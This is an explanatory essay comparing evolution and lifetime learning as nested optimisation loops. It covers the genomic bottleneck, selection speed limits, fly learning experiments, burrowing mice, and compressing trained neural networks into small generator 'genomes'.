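# Evolution as a nested optimisation loop: why genomes build learners, and how this compares with AI training

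## Evolution and learning as two nested optimisation processes

Natural selection and learning both fit animals to their surroundings, but at very different speeds. Natural selection takes many generations to change which genomes (the full sets of DNA that organisms inherit) are common in a population. Learning, a lasting change in an animal's behaviour that comes from its own experience, happens within a single lifetime. The two processes are nested because the brain that learns grows from an inherited genome, and what the animal learns affects how many offspring it leaves. Biologists have written about this arrangement since the 1890s, and more recently AI researchers have used it to think about how artificial systems acquire their abilities and goals.

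In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calls evolution the outer loop and learning within a lifetime the inner loop. In his example, a fruit-eating animal might evolve an innate (unlearned) tendency to look for trees, which remains useful because fruit grows on trees in every generation. But each animal has to learn where the local groves are, since their locations differ from one birthplace to the next.

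The same division of labour appears in the brain. Rodents track their location with place cells, neurons that become active when the animal is in a particular spot. Young rats form a map from these cells the first time they explore open ground outside the nest, so the capacity to make maps is innate, but they learn a new map in each new environment. Describing only two loops is a useful simplification. Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, splits the inner loop into slow learning of general skills (how to get around a city) and fast adaptation to a single task (finding one restaurant in a city never visited before).

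### Terms from biology and machine learning

Development is the growth of a fertilised egg into a body with a working nervous system. Neurons in that system influence one another through junctions called synapses, and much of learning consists of synapses becoming stronger or weaker. An artificial neural network loosely imitates this in software. Many simple units pass numbers to one another, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training a network means adjusting its weights.

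Gradient descent is the usual way to adjust a network's weights. A program measures the network's error on some data, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce that error, moves every weight a small step in that direction, and repeats. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. In-context learning does not change the weights. A trained language model given a few examples of an unfamiliar pattern in its input can often continue the pattern, and this adaptation exists only in the network's activity while it processes that input.

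Zador describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement algorithm in which the reward is the number of offspring. This reward provides very little information, roughly one number per life, but natural evolution compensates with quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years.

In machine learning, "learning" means any extraction of regularities from data into a network's weights, while in biology it means only what an individual acquires from experience. An artificial network that starts from random weights has to acquire both what an animal would inherit and what it would learn, which is one reason researchers disagree about which loop its training resembles.

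### The nested problem as a formula

With some simplification, the two loops fit into one line:

maximise over g:  Eₑ[ F( L(g, e) ) ]

Here g is a genome and e is an environment that an animal might be born into, including the position of the groves, the predators and the weather. L is development plus learning, the whole process that turns a genome into a behaving animal in that environment. L(g, e) is the resulting animal, with its particular synapses and habits. F is that animal's fitness, or expected reproductive success. Eₑ is the average over environments, weighted by how common each one is.

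The inner loop is inside L and does not calculate F. An animal learning where to find fruit responds to sweetness and hunger, and cannot know how many descendants it will have.

Reproduction copies g, with some mutation and, in sexual species, a reshuffling of two parents' genes. It does not copy L(g, e). The animal's map of the groves, along with every other change that experience made to its synapses, disappears when it dies, and its offspring start again from the genome. (They do not always start alone. Kawecki (2010), in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, notes that most songbirds learn their song by listening to their father, and human culture passes on vastly more. But each young bird still has to do the learning.)

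There is at least one apparent exception, in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which can learn to avoid a disease-causing strain of bacteria called PA14. In 2019 Coleen Murphy's group at Princeton reported that the worms' descendants avoided PA14 for up to four generations without ever encountering it. Craig Hunter's group at Harvard saw the effect in the offspring but not in the grandchildren. MacNeil (2025), in *Twists and turns in the story of learned avoidance*, traces part of the dispute to how each laboratory stopped the worms at the end of a test. Murphy's group used a chemical that immobilised them at the first bacteria they reached. Hunter's group mostly chilled the dish after an hour, which gave worms time to touch PA14, learn to avoid it and move away. This could have hidden the difference between the descendants of trained and untrained worms.

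A third group, Akinosho, Alexander, Floyd and colleagues (2025), repeated the experiment with the chemical in *Independent validation of transgenerational inheritance of learned pathogen avoidance in Caenorhabditis elegans*. Untrained worms moved towards PA14, while trained worms, their offspring and their grandchildren showed learned avoidance. This makes a real effect more likely, although Hunter's group had also used the chemical in a handful of tests and seen no learned avoidance in the grandchildren. The exception is still narrow. A small RNA molecule made by the bacterium triggers the inheritance, and it is hard to see how such a mechanism could pass on the location of a fruit tree.

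### Selecting a learner without selecting what it learns

Because fitness in the formula depends on L(g, e), selection acts only on how the animal turns out. Two genomes that lead to equally good behaviour are equally fit, even if one builds the behaviour in and the other leaves the animal to learn it. If the right behaviour keeps changing, a genome that produces a quick learner can spread even though no particular piece of learned content does.

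Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki set up this situation with fruit flies. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes eight populations that could lay their eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one of the jellies contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. Fresh jellies without quinine then replaced both for six more hours. The experimenters bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not been bitter, so a fly had to remember which fruit to avoid after the quinine was gone. The bitter fruit switched every generation. Eight control populations went through the same routine without quinine.

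A little algebra shows what this regime rewards. Let s be the share of eggs that learning moves onto the good fruit, and let b be an inborn lean towards orange. When orange is good, a fly lays ½ + s + b of its eggs in the right place; when pineapple is good, ½ + s − b. Numbers of descendants multiply across generations, so what counts over two generations is the product, (½ + s)² − b². More learning always helps. A lean in either direction gains in one generation slightly less than it loses in the next. (This is also a correction to the formula above: when a whole population meets the same environment at once and a different one later, the right average is the geometric mean, the one that goes with multiplication.)

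From about the fifteenth generation, the selected flies clearly avoided whichever fruit had been bitter hours earlier. A single 45-minute exposure to quinine shifted their choice, while control flies needed 135 to 225 minutes in total. The effect of a longer training session was still detectable in the selected flies three hours later, but had disappeared in the controls after two. Yet when Mery tested the flies without any quinine, at generations 23 and 46, the selected populations divided their eggs between orange and pineapple much as the controls did. The selected flies had evolved faster learning and longer memory, with no detectable change in their inborn preference for either fruit.

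The improvement also carried over to apple and tomato, which the flies had never encountered during selection. Kawecki reports that the same populations were better at learning to avoid an odour paired with violent shaking, a task that involves neither egg-laying nor bitterness. This is good evidence that selection had changed something fairly general, at least within learning from unpleasant experiences.

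### What selection and learning algorithms share mathematically

People have long compared evolution with learning, often loosely. *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning* (Frank, 2025) makes the comparison exact, starting from an equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970.

Take a population with several inherited types. Type i makes up a share qᵢ of the population, has a trait value θᵢ, and has relative fitness wᵢ, scaled so that the average is 1. After one generation its share is wᵢqᵢ. The change in the population's average trait value is then

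change in mean θ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

The first term, the covariance, measures how much fitness and the trait rise together. It gives the change due to some types leaving more offspring than others, while the second term gives the change due to offspring differing from their parents.

Suppose half the flies in a population have a learning score of 0.2 and a relative fitness of 0.9, and the other half have a learning score of 0.4 and a relative fitness of 1.1. If offspring match their parents exactly, the second term is zero. The better learners make up 55% of the next generation, and the mean score rises from 0.30 to 0.31.

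Frank then rewrites the covariance as a product. It equals the variance of the trait (0.01 in the example) times the slope of fitness against the trait (here 1). With many traits at once the variance becomes a matrix M and the slope a list of numbers f, and the whole change takes the form

Δθ = M f + b + ξ

where b collects systematic changes that do not come from differences in success, and ξ is random noise. Frank calls f the force, M the metric and b the bias.

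Gradient descent has the same form. Its f is the slope of performance with respect to each weight, its M is a fixed step size, and plain gradient descent has no b or ξ. More elaborate training methods add these terms, for instance as momentum, which keeps the weights moving in the direction of earlier steps.

For the nested case, Frank makes one change, calculating fitness at θ plus whatever the individual learns during its life but passing on only θ. The slope f then measures how an inherited starting point affects success after learning, which is the fly result in symbols. If parents did pass on what they had learned, those changes would appear in the second term of Price's equation, and Frank points out that the search would then move towards good responses to the particular challenge and away from a better learning process.

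The shared form proves less than the word "law" suggests. Frank is explicit that the equation is a way of dividing up change, true by definition, and not an empirical hypothesis. It does not imply that evolution and gradient descent will find similar solutions or work at similar speeds, but it does show where they differ. Gradient descent calculates its slope at a single set of weights, from a performance measure that somebody wrote down. Natural selection has no written fitness function, and its slope exists only as differences in success among living variants. An engineer can also choose M, whereas in a population M is the existing heritable variation, and even the steepest slope produces no change where that variation is absent.

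### Limits of calling evolution an optimiser

No agent in nature chooses g, although "maximise over g" suggests one. Selection also has no foresight, so a mutation gains no advantage now from being useful in a hundred generations. Frank notes that strong selection in one direction uses up the variation in that direction, so the population responds less and less until mutation restores the variation. By contrast, CMA-ES, an engineered search method that also compares a population of candidates, is designed to maintain enough variation to keep searching.

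Fitness also depends on what the rest of the population does. Suppose selfish individuals always leave half an offspring more than cooperative ones, but everyone leaves fewer as selfishness spreads. For example, if p is the selfish share, cooperators leave 3 − 2p offspring and selfish individuals leave 3.5 − 2p. Selection favours the selfish type at every step, and so lowers the average from 3 offspring to 1.5. In general, mean fitness falls when the harm that a spreading type does to fitness across the population outweighs its own advantage (Svensson and Connallon, 2018, *How frequency-dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*).

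This only appears to contradict the fundamental theorem of natural selection, in which the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher equated the increase in mean fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. Because a variance cannot be negative, the theorem seems to imply that fitness never falls. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) explains that the theorem covers only the direct effect of selection, a resolution also due to Price. Fisher put everything else under "deterioration of the environment", including any harm that selection itself does to the social environment.

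The rest of the environment changes too. *Causes of maladaptation* (2019) includes a case in which algae adapted to warmer water faster than the water fleas that eat them, which left the fleas worse at exploiting their food.

Genetic drift is the change in gene frequencies caused by luck in who survives and breeds. It matters most in small populations, where a useful variant can vanish because its few carriers happened to die. In Mery's fly experiment, an accidental insecticide poisoning at generation 27 wiped out one selected population and one control population, and cut another to about 20 adults. The experimenters suspended selection for five generations while the flies recovered. Part of the gain in learning disappeared, and progress was slower afterwards, which Mery thought was probably because the populations had lost genetic variation.

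Biologists still disagree about how far evolution can be described as optimisation. Population geneticists tend to distrust the description, while many who study behaviour still treat animals as if they were trying to maximise fitness. In *Natural Selection and the Maximization of Fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2016) examined the main attempts to justify that habit with a general theorem and found that none establishes a biologically significant principle. He suggests looking instead for principles that hold under stated conditions, and then showing that the conditions held when a particular trait evolved. The nested formula is safest as a hypothesis of this kind, about one trait in one population. It is a good hypothesis for egg-laying in Mery's flies, because the flies had heritable variation to start with and the experimenters kept to one breeding rule for dozens of generations,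 but nobody has a comparable record for the human brain.

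## How much wiring a genome can specify

Everything that natural selection has favoured about a brain has to reach the next generation through a single fertilised cell, from which development rebuilds the brain. The DNA in that cell is far too short to list the connections in a large brain, a mismatch Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. The mismatch is simple to calculate, but researchers who use the term disagree about what the bottleneck consists of.

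### Counting the connections

DNA is a chain of nucleotides. There are four kinds, so each carries at most two bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no choices. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, so it can hold at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes.

Zador compares this with a list of the brain's connections. A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses in total. Recording which of the 10¹¹ neurons a synapse leads to takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so the whole list needs about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

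Dividing the list by the genome gives a ratio of about 6 × 10⁵, slightly under the "six orders of magnitude" that Zador mentions. The difference hardly matters, since the inputs are rough. Leaving out the order of each neuron's 1,000 targets would shorten the list to about 28 bits per synapse, while recording the strength of each synapse would add a few bits. Even at one bit per synapse, the list would be about 17,000 times longer than the genome.

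A genome can be large enough to specify every connection in a small nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a genome of about 10⁸ nucleotides, or 2 × 10⁸ bits. A table with one bit for every possible connection needs 302 × 302 entries, or about 9 × 10⁴ bits (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). The worm's genome could hold more than 2,000 such tables. Its wiring is also largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain, as expected if the genome specified each connection.

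If a human-sized genome did nothing except list synapses, at 1,000 per neuron, it would run out of space at roughly 330,000 neurons, well below the number in a mammal's brain.

### How much of the genome carries information

A figure of 0.75 gigabytes is a high estimate, because the exact sequence of most human DNA makes little difference to survival. Geneticists can estimate how much does matter by comparing species. Harmful mutations tend to disappear, so important bases change more slowly than they would through mutation alone. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) reviews a comparison of 240 mammals that found this constraint on at least 332 million of 2.85 billion human bases, or 11.6%. The comparison could identify only about a third of the constrained bases individually. An earlier estimate of the total was 253 million.

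*The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses variation among living people to study noncoding DNA. This DNA makes up the great majority of the genome and does not code for proteins, but it includes the switches that control genes. The researchers infer that mutations are harmful in about 7–9% of it. Most of these harmful mutations lower fitness by less than one part in a thousand.

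At two bits per base, 332 million bases hold 6.6 × 10⁸ bits, or 83 megabytes. The list of synapses is 5.6 million times too long to fit, so Zador's figure of six orders of magnitude is right for the part of the genome that selection visibly maintains. Those 83 megabytes have to specify the liver and the immune system as well as the brain.

This is still not a strict limit. Several different sequences can often do the same job, so a constrained base usually carries less than two bits. But selection too weak to detect at a single base could contribute a good deal of information across millions of bases.

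### How fast selection can add information

A genome with room for more information still has to acquire it. Selection adds information through differences in who reproduces, and several biologists have tried to estimate how much it can add per generation.

The neuroscientist Robert Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit he first published in 1995 on how much information a species can gain through selection. In the long run, he argues, the gain per generation is at most log₂ of half the number of offspring per couple. If a couple has 16 offspring and two survive to breed, one in eight has been selected, so the limit is 3 bits. He expects the real figure to be around one bit per generation for all the species' traits together. For example, if half of a population has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection eventually makes every eye blue, the species has gained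 one bit.

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura had reached a similar figure by a different method. He based the information gained on the fitness a population loses while a better gene variant replaces an older one. His numbers give about 0.29 bits per generation, and he estimated that animals had gained roughly 10⁸ bits since the start of the Cambrian period 500 million years ago. Worden's estimate for the brain is lower. He assumes that the brain gains a tenth of a bit per generation over 100 million generations, which limits the design of any animal's brain to about 10 million bits, or just over a megabyte.

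The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sexual reproduction makes evolution much faster. In his model a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Reshuffling two parents' genes keeps producing offspring whose fitness varies by about √G. If the less fit half die, average fitness rises by roughly √G every generation. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, that would be around 10,000 bits per generation.

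Worden calls the additive assumption absurd. He argues that enzymes that work in a chain multiply each other's effects, and that a complex organ can fail completely if one part is wrong. The point about organs is stronger than the one about enzymes, because MacKay's model only uses fitness to rank individuals, and multiplying the effects of good genes gives the same ranking as adding them.

Worden also works through an example of a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design. He splits the design into ten stages of 4 bits. Each stage raises fitness by 2% and takes about 130 generations to spread, so the organ takes about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. But this calculation assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one has spread. With sexual reproduction, improvements that don't depend on one another can spread at the same time and come together in the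 same descendants.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit:

ΔD ≤ k N C

D is the information in the population, in bits, and measures how far selection has shifted the population's likely genetic make-up from what mutation and chance alone would have produced. ΔD is the gain in one generation, N is the number of individuals, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 when selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, a measure of how unequally individuals reproduce. It is zero if all individuals have the same fitness, and about 0.03 bits if half the population has a relative fitness of 0.8 and the other half 1.2.

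With N = 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations that is 6 × 10⁸ bits, or 10% of the human genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that this happened, because some selection was probably strong, which yields fewer bits for the same C, and changing conditions could have undone earlier gains.

Kimura and Worden left out genetic drift, so their earlier limits lack the factor N. Weak selection only has to shift the odds that a new variant will spread through the whole population by drift, and it gains at most N bits per unit of cost. Selection so strong that only the carriers of one variant can breed gains just one bit per unit.

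Field and laboratory evidence also casts doubt on a tight universal limit. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane assumed that at most 10% of deaths could be selective, meaning that they help change which gene variants are common. He concluded that a species could replace one variant with another only about once in 300 generations. In *Substitution load revisited*, Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025) checked the assumption against records of 517 genetic types of the small plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* grown in eight environments. Far more than 10% of deaths were selective in all eight. These were experimental plots, not wild populations, but they also argue that no general formula for a speed limit exists, because the limit depends on whether selection acts before or after crowding kills the surplus young.

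Recent human evolution has also involved more selection than people thought. *Massive Ancient-DNA Study Reveals Natural Selection Has Accelerated in Recent Human Evolution* (Dutchen, 2026) reports that nearly 16,000 ancient genomes show selection acting on hundreds of genes in West Eurasia within the last 10,000 years. Selection on these genes does not mean that hundreds of replacements were completed, so the finding doesn't directly refute Haldane.

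Selection also has to maintain the information it has gained, because mutation keeps damaging it. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this to argue that the human genome could hold at most 25 megabytes of meaningful information. He divided one bit of selection per generation by a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸ per base, which gives 10⁸ bases. In *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, Yudkowsky explains why computer simulations did not support this limit. Individuals with many harmful mutations are the most likely to die, so one death can remove several mutations at once. In a simulation by Hledík and colleagues, 1,000 gene positions under very weak selection each held less than a tenth of a bit, but together they held 88 bits. Maintaining those 88 bits took only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation.

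The estimates differ a great deal, but none of them comes close to a list of human synapses:

| Estimate | Bits | Times too small for the list |
|---|---|---|
| Whole human genome at two bits per base (Hledík and colleagues) | 6 × 10⁹ | 600,000 |
| Constrained bases at two bits each (Ponting) | 6.6 × 10⁸ | 5.6 million |
| Gained by animals since the Cambrian (Kimura) | 10⁸ | 37 million |
| Design of any animal brain (Worden) | 10⁷ | 370 million |

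Selection could not have filled in the list even if the genome had unlimited space. At 600 bits per generation, 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits would take about six trillion generations.

### Wiring a large brain from short rules

A genome of G bits can specify at most 2^G different wirings. Vastly more are possible, so almost all of them are out of reach. But almost all possible wirings are random and useless to any animal, and this count doesn't show whether the useful ones are among the few that a short description can produce.

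Some large networks have short descriptions. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" builds a grid of any size, and it is the same length for a billion neurons as for a hundred. Chemical markers on the surface of cells allow more complex patterns, because a growing nerve fibre can use them to find its target. If a brain had 1,000 types of neuron, each with its own combination of markers, a table of which types connect to which would need a million bits, a tiny part of even the 83 megabytes. The table would not specify which individual cells connect, so that would have to depend on chance or experience.

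Repetition saves more, because the genome can describe a circuit once and let development copy it. Much of the cortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, looks like many copies of one small circuit with local variations, and the wiring of the visual cortex closely resembles that of the auditory cortex. Copying would also explain how the human brain could grow so much in about two million years. At 20 years per generation, that is only 100,000 generations, and even a full bit per generation for the brain would add just 1% to Worden's 10 million bits. Worden concludes that humans mostly have more of the circuits that other primates have.

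Shuvaev and colleagues note that identical repeated modules can help an animal see edges, but cannot by themselves encode a spider's ability to build a web or a rat's inborn fear of the smell of foxes. Those abilities require the genome's rules to make particular circuits different from their neighbours.

A description can also be short because it leaves the details to learning. Zador's example is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules. This takes one sentence to state, but it produces a good player only if something carries out the search. Similarly, a genome that builds a learner can leave out details that the learner then has to acquire.

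### The genome as a generative model

In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) reject the popular comparison of a genome to a blueprint. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, but genes don't correspond to parts of the body in this way. A blueprint also shows the finished product without explaining how to construct it. They find a computer program a somewhat better comparison, since development proceeds in steps, but a program suggests explicit instructions that someone could read off in order. DNA sequences instead determine how readily particular molecules bind to one another, and these affinities influence which genes are active in which cells.

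Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image through this layer and then reconstructs it. If the training images are all of horses, the network has to find a small set of numbers, called latent variables, that capture what horses have in common. A variational autoencoder represents each latent variable as a range of likely values, so drawing new values from these ranges produces images of new horses. In Mitchell and Cheney's comparison, development is the decoder that turns the genome's compressed description into an organism, and evolution is the encoder that produced the description.

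Viewing the genome as a generative model, rather than a blueprint, explains how breeders can change one trait while leaving the average of the others roughly unchanged. They do this routinely, even though most traits depend on thousands of genetic variants and most variants affect several traits. Similarly, a user of an image generator can often change the age of a generated face without changing its expression. The generator's latent variables are thoroughly mixed together, but particular combinations of them control each feature.

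A genome can also rely on information it does not contain. Proteins fold and membranes stretch according to physics, so the genome does not have to specify how. This shortens the description, but it does not increase the number of designs that 6 × 10⁹ bits can distinguish, because physics is the same for every genome.

Unlike an autoencoder, an embryo has to build its own decoder as it grows, with each new type of cell reading different parts of the DNA. The comparison is weakest for the encoder, because nothing in nature takes a particular brain and calculates a genome that would rebuild it, as an autoencoder calculates a compressed description of a particular image. Evolution can only try variants and keep those whose carriers do well. Mitchell and Cheney list as an open question how this process assigns credit to the right genetic changes, and for now their account is more a proposal for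 building models than a tested theory.

### Lungfish and spare DNA

Selection could presumably have made genomes larger, so lack of space is probably not what kept innate knowledge out of them. Zador points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of the human one. He suggests that a small genome may even be useful, because it favours wiring rules that work in many situations over rules that fit only one.

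Forty human genomes would hold 2.4 × 10¹¹ bits, which is still 15,000 times too little to list the synapses of a human brain. Even a genome as large as the lungfish's therefore couldn't hold such a list, but its size makes a shortage of DNA a less likely explanation for the modest amount of detail in genomes.

But the lungfish's extra DNA does not hold anything like 40 times as many instructions. *The Lungfish Transcriptome* documents a little over 20,000 protein-coding genes in the West African species, close to the human number. *Giant lungfish genome elucidates the conquest of land by vertebrates* attributes much of the recent growth of the Australian lungfish's genome to a kind of mobile DNA that spreads by copying itself. *Relaxation of Natural Selection in the Evolution of the Giant Lungfish Genomes* finds signs of weakened selection in lungfish genes, and proposes that these genomes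 grew because selection against the extra DNA was weak.

Lungfish therefore show that animals can carry idle DNA with little harm. So do humans, who have about 2.5 billion bases under no detected constraint. Useful DNA is harder to maintain, because selection has to keep removing the mutations that damage it. Hledík and colleagues calculate that weak selection could in principle maintain more information than a typical genome has room for, but interactions between genes and strong selection on some of them would increase the amount of selection needed. Nobody has worked out how much information a real animal's genome could maintain.

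### What the bottleneck consists of

People often use the term "genomic bottleneck" for different obstacles. Some mean limited storage, and the genome does have too few bits to list every neural connection explicitly. But limited storage is a much weaker explanation for why a genome with billions of spare bases doesn't contain a few more useful skills.

Others think the main difficulty is that a genome controls the brain only indirectly, through development. It can make an infant take an interest in people, but it is hard to imagine which mutations would install the rules of arithmetic. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a related view from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who traces all human goals to fairly simple, genetically specified circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. These circuits send training signals to the parts of the brain that learn. One reason to expect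 this is that a genome cannot easily refer to a concept the brain has not yet learned.

Indirect control through development can still produce quite specific behaviour when selection has had time to shape it. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and Zador notes that pups fostered by another species still dig like their biological parents.

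A third explanation is that learned content has no way back into the genes. Even the worms that inherit avoidance of one bacterium pass it on through small RNA molecules, which leave the DNA sequence unchanged. If the human genome were a million times larger, children would still be born without their parents' knowledge, because nothing would write that knowledge into the DNA, and selection would need trillions of generations to fill the space. If parents could write to a genome of the present size, its unconstrained bases alone could hold about 600 megabytes, enough for a large library of text. But development would also need some way of turning that text into synapses.

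Children don't inherit what their parents learn, and the lack of a route from the brain back to the genome seems a better explanation for this than the genome's size. Engineers don't face this barrier with artificial networks because they can copy the learned weights in full. The genome's indirect control over wiring is more relevant to which kinds of innate knowledge evolve easily.

Inheriting more may also often bring little benefit. A colt can walk within hours of birth, so a large brain does not prevent a genome from supplying a working skill early. Human infants may be unable to walk at birth partly because they don't need to walk so early. Separating these explanations requires some idea of how much behaviour a small genome can specify before any learning. Shuvaev and colleagues investigated this by compressing trained artificial networks.

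## Compressing a trained network into a small genome

Some elaborate behaviour is inherited genetically, and burrowing mice are a well-studied example. The oldfield mouse, *Peromyscus polionotus*, which lives in open country in the south-eastern United States, digs a long entrance tunnel to a nest chamber, then a second tunnel that climbs from the nest and stops just below the surface. If a snake comes in through the entrance, the mouse can break out through the second tunnel. Its sister species, the deer mouse *Peromyscus maniculatus*, digs a short burrow with a single tunnel.

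### Burrowing without lessons

In *The evolution of burrowing behaviour in deer mice (genus Peromyscus)*, Weber and Hoekstra (2009) tested seven species from colonies that had lived in captivity for 11 to 58 years. They left each mouse in an enclosure of sandy soil for 48 hours, then filled its burrow with foam and measured the cast. The oldfield mice's longest burrows averaged 42 cm, and eight of the ten animals added an escape tunnel. Deer mice dug much smaller burrows, and two other species never dug a proper burrow. In *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra later tested oldfield and deer mice that had never touched sand, and each species still dug its own kind of burrow.

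To test whether pups learn to burrow from the adults that raise them, Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017) swapped pups between oldfield mice and deer mice (*Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*). Escape tunnels were dug by 8 of the 16 oldfield mice raised by deer mice, compared with 22 of the 53 raised by their own species. Deer mice raised by oldfield mice never dug one. Oldfield mice also start younger. One dug a complete burrow at 17 days old, a week before the usual age of weaning, while no deer mouse did so before 27 days. Faster physical growth doesn't explain this, because young oldfield mice are smaller than deer mice of the same age and run less on a wheel.

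Metz and colleagues point out that swapping pups after birth cannot rule out an influence from the womb. The hybrids bred by Weber and colleagues make that explanation unlikely. All 13 had a deer mouse mother, yet all dug escape tunnels, and their entrance tunnels were about as long as those of oldfield mice.

Weber and colleagues then crossed the hybrids back to deer mice and compared the DNA and burrows of 272 offspring. Three regions of the genome affected the length of the entrance tunnel, and the oldfield version of each added about 3 cm. A separate region affected whether a mouse dug an escape tunnel. In *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution*, Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues (2023) bred one oldfield region, less than 0.5% of the genome, into deer mice. Average burrow length rose from 11.0 to 13.6 cm. These mice more often used both hind legs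 to kick loose sand behind them, but they didn't spend more time digging.

A few regions of DNA can therefore make a large difference to an innate skill. This doesn't show how much DNA the whole skill needs, because both species have the same digging movements and evolution only had to adjust how they use them.

### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues used artificial networks to measure how short a description of a whole skill can be. The p-network, for phenotype (an organism's form and behaviour), performs the task. A much smaller g-network, for genome, generates the p-network's weights.

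Each neuron in the p-network has a binary label, which represents the chemical markers on a real neuron. To set the weight of the connection between two neurons, a program feeds both labels into the g-network, which outputs the weight. Repeating this for every connection produces the complete p-network. The g-network can be far smaller than a list of the weights it generates.

The first task was to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. The p-network had 784 input neurons (one per pixel), 800 neurons in a middle layer, ten outputs and 636,010 parameters (adjustable numbers). Each neuron's label had ten binary digits. A pixel's label gave its horizontal and vertical position in a code that changes by only one digit between neighbours, which makes it easy for the g-network to treat nearby pixels alike.

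Training ran in a cycle:

1. The p-network trains on 10,000 images by gradient descent. In the first cycle it starts from random weights.
2. The g-network trains to reproduce the weights that the p-network has just learned. Its inputs are pairs of labels, and its error is the difference between its output and the learned weight.
3. The g-network generates a full set of weights, which replaces the learned ones.
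4. The p-network starts the next cycle from these weights.

Shuvaev and colleagues repeated this cycle 500 times. The g-network is too small to copy the learned weights exactly, so step 3 usually makes the p-network worse, and the next round of training restores its performance. Each round starts from weights that the g-network can produce, so the cycles tend towards solutions that work well and have a short description.

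The researchers had to change the method for deeper networks. An untrained g-network generated such poor weights for a nine-layer p-network that the p-network could not learn from them. They let the p-network keep most of its own learned weights in the early cycles, and increased the g-network's share as the g-network improved.

They write the overall goal as minimising

J = E₀(G) + λH(G)

where G is the set of parameters in the g-network. E₀(G) is the p-network's error when it first receives its weights from the g-network, before any further training. H(G) is the amount of information in the artificial genome, which they approximate by counting its parameters, and λ sets how heavily a larger genome counts against a solution. In practice they chose a size for the g-network and then reduced the error as far as possible at that size.

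### How well the generated networks performed

For the digits, one version of the artificial genome had 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer than the p-network. The network it generated recognised 94% of new digits without further training, while an ordinary fully trained network reached 98%. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights among the connections, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing. The g-network had therefore captured which weight each connection should have, as well as the general range of values.

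The other tasks were CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten categories such as cats and cars; BeamRider, a video game about shooting down enemy ships; and HalfCheetah, a simulated animal that has to run forward as fast as it can without using too much force.

| Task | Parameters in p-network | Compression | Before further training | Ordinary network, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
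| Digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4 million | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |
| BeamRider | 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | close to full score | full score |
| HalfCheetah | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | close to full score | full score |

The BeamRider result is less impressive than its compression suggests, because training only about doubles the score of a random network in that game, so the g-network had less skill to preserve. The HalfCheetah result is more impressive than its compression suggests, because its p-network was small to begin with. Dividing each p-network's size by its compression gives genomes of similar size, about 1,240 parameters for HalfCheetah and about 920 for BeamRider. A compression ratio therefore partly measures how oversized the original network was. Shuvaev and colleagues note that deleting weights can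 often remove 90% of a network's parameters with little loss.

Barabási and Beynon (2021), in *Complex Computation from Developmental Priors*, compressed a similar digit network about 4,000-fold and still got more than 80% of the digits right. In their model, each neuron's position determines which genes are active in it, and a small table of interactions between genes determines the weights. They compared this with a generic, non-biological method in which training can change the weights only along a limited number of random directions. For a network with a middle layer, the generic method needed about as many parameters as the gene model to reach the same accuracy. Much of the compression therefore seems to be possible because recognising digits is an easy task, whatever the wiring rules.

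A list of the synapses in a human brain would take up 600,000 times the capacity of the human genome, and none of these ratios is close to that. But the method may become more efficient as networks grow, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label. Labels for 10¹¹ neurons need 37 digits. Experiments with a few million weights can't settle whether a small g-network could turn those labels into a useful brain.

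### Effects on later learning

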